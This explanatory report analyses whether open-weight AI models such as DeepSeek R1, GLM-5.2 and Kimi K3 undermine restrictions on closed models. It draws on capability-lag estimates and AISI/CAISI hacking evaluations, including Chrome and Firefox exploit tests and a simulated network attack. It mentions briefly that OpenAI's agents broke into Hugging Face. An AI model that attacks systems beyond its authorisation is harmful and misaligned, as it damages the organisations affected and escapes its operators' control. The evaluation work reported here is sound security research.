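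Italy's order against DeepSeek in January 2025 was one of several government actions against the company's app. Australia banned the app from government devices in early February. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads on 15 February, although people who already had the app could keep using it. DeepSeek changed some of its practices, and the app returned to Korean app stores in late April.

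These measures did not affect copies of R1, the model behind the app, because DeepSeek had published its weights on 20 January. On 29 January, the day before the Italian order, Microsoft began offering R1 through its Azure cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later told the US Senate that the company did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app, partly because their data might go to China. In February the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors.

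Microsoft could ban DeepSeek's app and still sell the R1 model without contradicting itself, because prompts sent to R1 on Azure don't go to DeepSeek. Similarly, a privacy regulator that objects to where the data goes has no reason to regard running the weights locally as evasion, since that resolves the objection. But if a government thinks the model itself is dangerous, blocking the app only makes the model less convenient to use.

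### An average lag of four to six months

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It counted the time since that date as the lag.

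The test sets a low bar for open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times using random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's main score also had to be higher, the lag would grow to six months.

The frontier of the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and an earlier Epoch estimate gave about 15. At that pace, four months corresponds to about 5 points:

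- 14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points
- 15 × 4/12 = 5 points

However, Epoch measured the gap directly at 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The generous test probably explains most of the difference, because a six-month lag would correspond to 7 or 7.5 points. At the same pace, 8 points corresponds to between six and seven months, so "about half a year" describes the gap in spring 2026 better than "four months".

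Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, is a typical example. It scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Epoch's range for K2.6 is 148 to 159, so small differences between models mean little.

The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimise more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis published on LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and these hosts may run a degraded version of the model. Epoch may also understate the gap because it leaves out closed models that lack enough public results, and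 the leading laboratories sometimes withhold their best models.

### The lag on hacking tasks

In July 2026 AISI reported that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on hacking tasks, based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, it looked for an older closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

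AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise across about 20 computers that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected network would have. AISI also did little to get the best performance from the open models, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly.

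AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking. The latest figure is less favourable to open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its cyber index. AISI and Epoch AI use different tasks and methods, so the figures do not show that the gap widened again.

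Both figures describe how long open models took to match older closed models, and matching the newest ones may take longer. AISI says that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If open models stayed six months behind that trend, they would match Mythos Preview in May 2027, about 13 months after its release. This is a rough projection, and a better training method could bring the date forward.

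### A casual user, a business and an attacker

An average also hides large differences between tasks. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on the same benchmarks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths for school students (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 0.9 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.5 |
| Public software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 14.3 |
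| Unpublished software problems (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 38.4 |
| Turning known Chrome flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 35.8 |

The gaps in the table average about 18 points, but that figure doesn't describe any of the tests very well. Someone who uses a chatbot for homework or letters would rarely notice the difference between these models. They would probably miss familiar features, such as saved conversations, more than the model itself.

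A business is more likely to notice the gap, especially if it uses AI for programming. The gap is much wider on CAISI's private PortBench than on the public software test, so a company should try a substitute on its own code before trusting a published score. Still, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for. Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attack simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A business that runs the weights itself also knows that no developer will retire the model.

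For a capable attacker, a model that lags the leading closed models by a few months can make the difference between an attack that works and one that fails. In a joint test published in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked Kimi K3 to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most dangerous step, while the leading closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3's overall score was 32%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

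K3 is still capable enough to threaten a small, badly protected company. It completed the entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and an attacker can keep trying. Two closed models succeeded in six and seven attempts, but the testers had turned off their outer safeguards. A criminal who can't get past those safeguards may find K3 more useful than a stronger model that keeps refusing, since K3 attempted all of this work despite its own safeguards.

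Some attacks need less skill. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. This cost roughly $1,000 per release, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. The fixes were already public, and a fix helps an attacker find the flaw. Firefox users would have been little safer if every closed model had refused to help.

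### Talk of sovereignty and actual switching

After the June order against Claude Fable 5, European officials called for technological sovereignty, and Indian commentators called for domestic and open models. In August the French developer Mistral advertised open models, hosting within Europe and new data centres as the basis for "sovereign AI". This advertising shows that Mistral expected demand, but not that customers had switched.

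Government spending is also hard to attribute to the shutdown, because the largest programmes began before it. India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion, and a year later chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national language model. The EU announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in February 2025. The shutdown gave supporters of these programmes a better argument, but measuring its effect would require knowing what governments added to their budgets afterwards.

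There is little evidence that customers left American models because of the order. The shutdown was short and left Anthropic's older models available, so most customers had little reason to rebuild their products. The best-documented switches followed other cut-offs. For example, Chinese developers had to replace OpenAI's API in 2024, and one of Anthropic's partners changed models to keep a US government contract.

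Demand for open models rose in the summer. Cloutier and colleagues describe the two months to late August as a breakout period, and Interconnected reports that Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups after launching K3. But K3 appeared two weeks after Fable 5 returned, and many K3 users probably wanted a strong model at a low price. Spending records from the same customers before and after the shutdown would help to separate that motive from the need to replace Fable 5.

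Open weights give a government only part of what it means by sovereignty. An Indian ministry that installs K3 can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides, and can keep its data in-house. But the ministry has no right to the next version. Interconnected notes that Alibaba has experimented with offering the most advanced version of its Qwen model only through its own cloud, and Moonshot could do the same with K3's successor. A country that depends on published Chinese weights would then have a model that slowly became outdated. It would also need chips to run the model, and American companies design most of the best ones.

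### Whether substitutes defeat restrictions

One side of the dispute holds that restricting access is futile or counterproductive. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg argued in an August essay that US restrictions benefit foreign laboratories. Zuckerberg has an interest in this view because Meta had just released an open model, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. If a blocked user can download something nearly as good, the restriction prevents little harm and the developer can no longer see what that user is doing. Defenders also lose a tool. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

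This position needs evidence on three points: that cut-off users move, that the substitute is good enough for the same harmful task, and that their old provider would otherwise have caught them. The second is well supported for some tasks, such as the Firefox attacks and the findings that led to the June order, which an open Chinese model could reproduce. The other two are much less certain. OpenAI could not tell whether a phishing group that had asked about DeepSeek ever used it. Several banned groups came back to ChatGPT even though open models were available, which suggests they considered the alternatives worse or less convenient.

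The other side argues that delay, cost and lower quality still reduce harm. Cost is the weakest of these arguments, since AISI found open models much cheaper than the closed models they matched. The strongest is quality, because K3 failed the most dangerous step in all 41 exploit tasks. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He said that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital can't.

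His example also shows the limits of a delay. Six months' warning helps a hospital only if, within that time, someone fixes the flaws in its software and the hospital installs the updates. Project Glasswing's members found thousands of serious flaws but could not get them fixed as quickly as they found them. To show that a delay works, its supporters would need to know what share of those flaws remained unpatched on ordinary organisations' computers when an open model became able to exploit them. They would also need to show that attackers had not found another route to the closed model.

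The most sensible test of a restriction is to compare the restricted model with the best open model on the task that worries officials. If the open model can already do the task, the restriction mainly moves users to a system that nobody monitors. If the open model fails, as K3 did at running its own code through Chrome, keeping the stronger model from attackers could prevent real harm for several months. Officials would have to repeat the comparison with each major open release.

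Many restrictions cover uses that don't require a frontier model, so the lag in open models hardly matters for them. A year-old open model is good enough to sort intercepted phone calls or hold a sexual conversation with a teenager. Blocking access through one provider can still help, because a teenager may not bother to install a model at home. That protection will weaken as open models become easier to run, and Muse Glimmer already runs on a laptop.

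The US government has little power over the release of foreign weights. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing closed models does not yet cover open ones. The results of the joint British and American test of K3 came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the model's weights, and neither government could have required Moonshot to wait.
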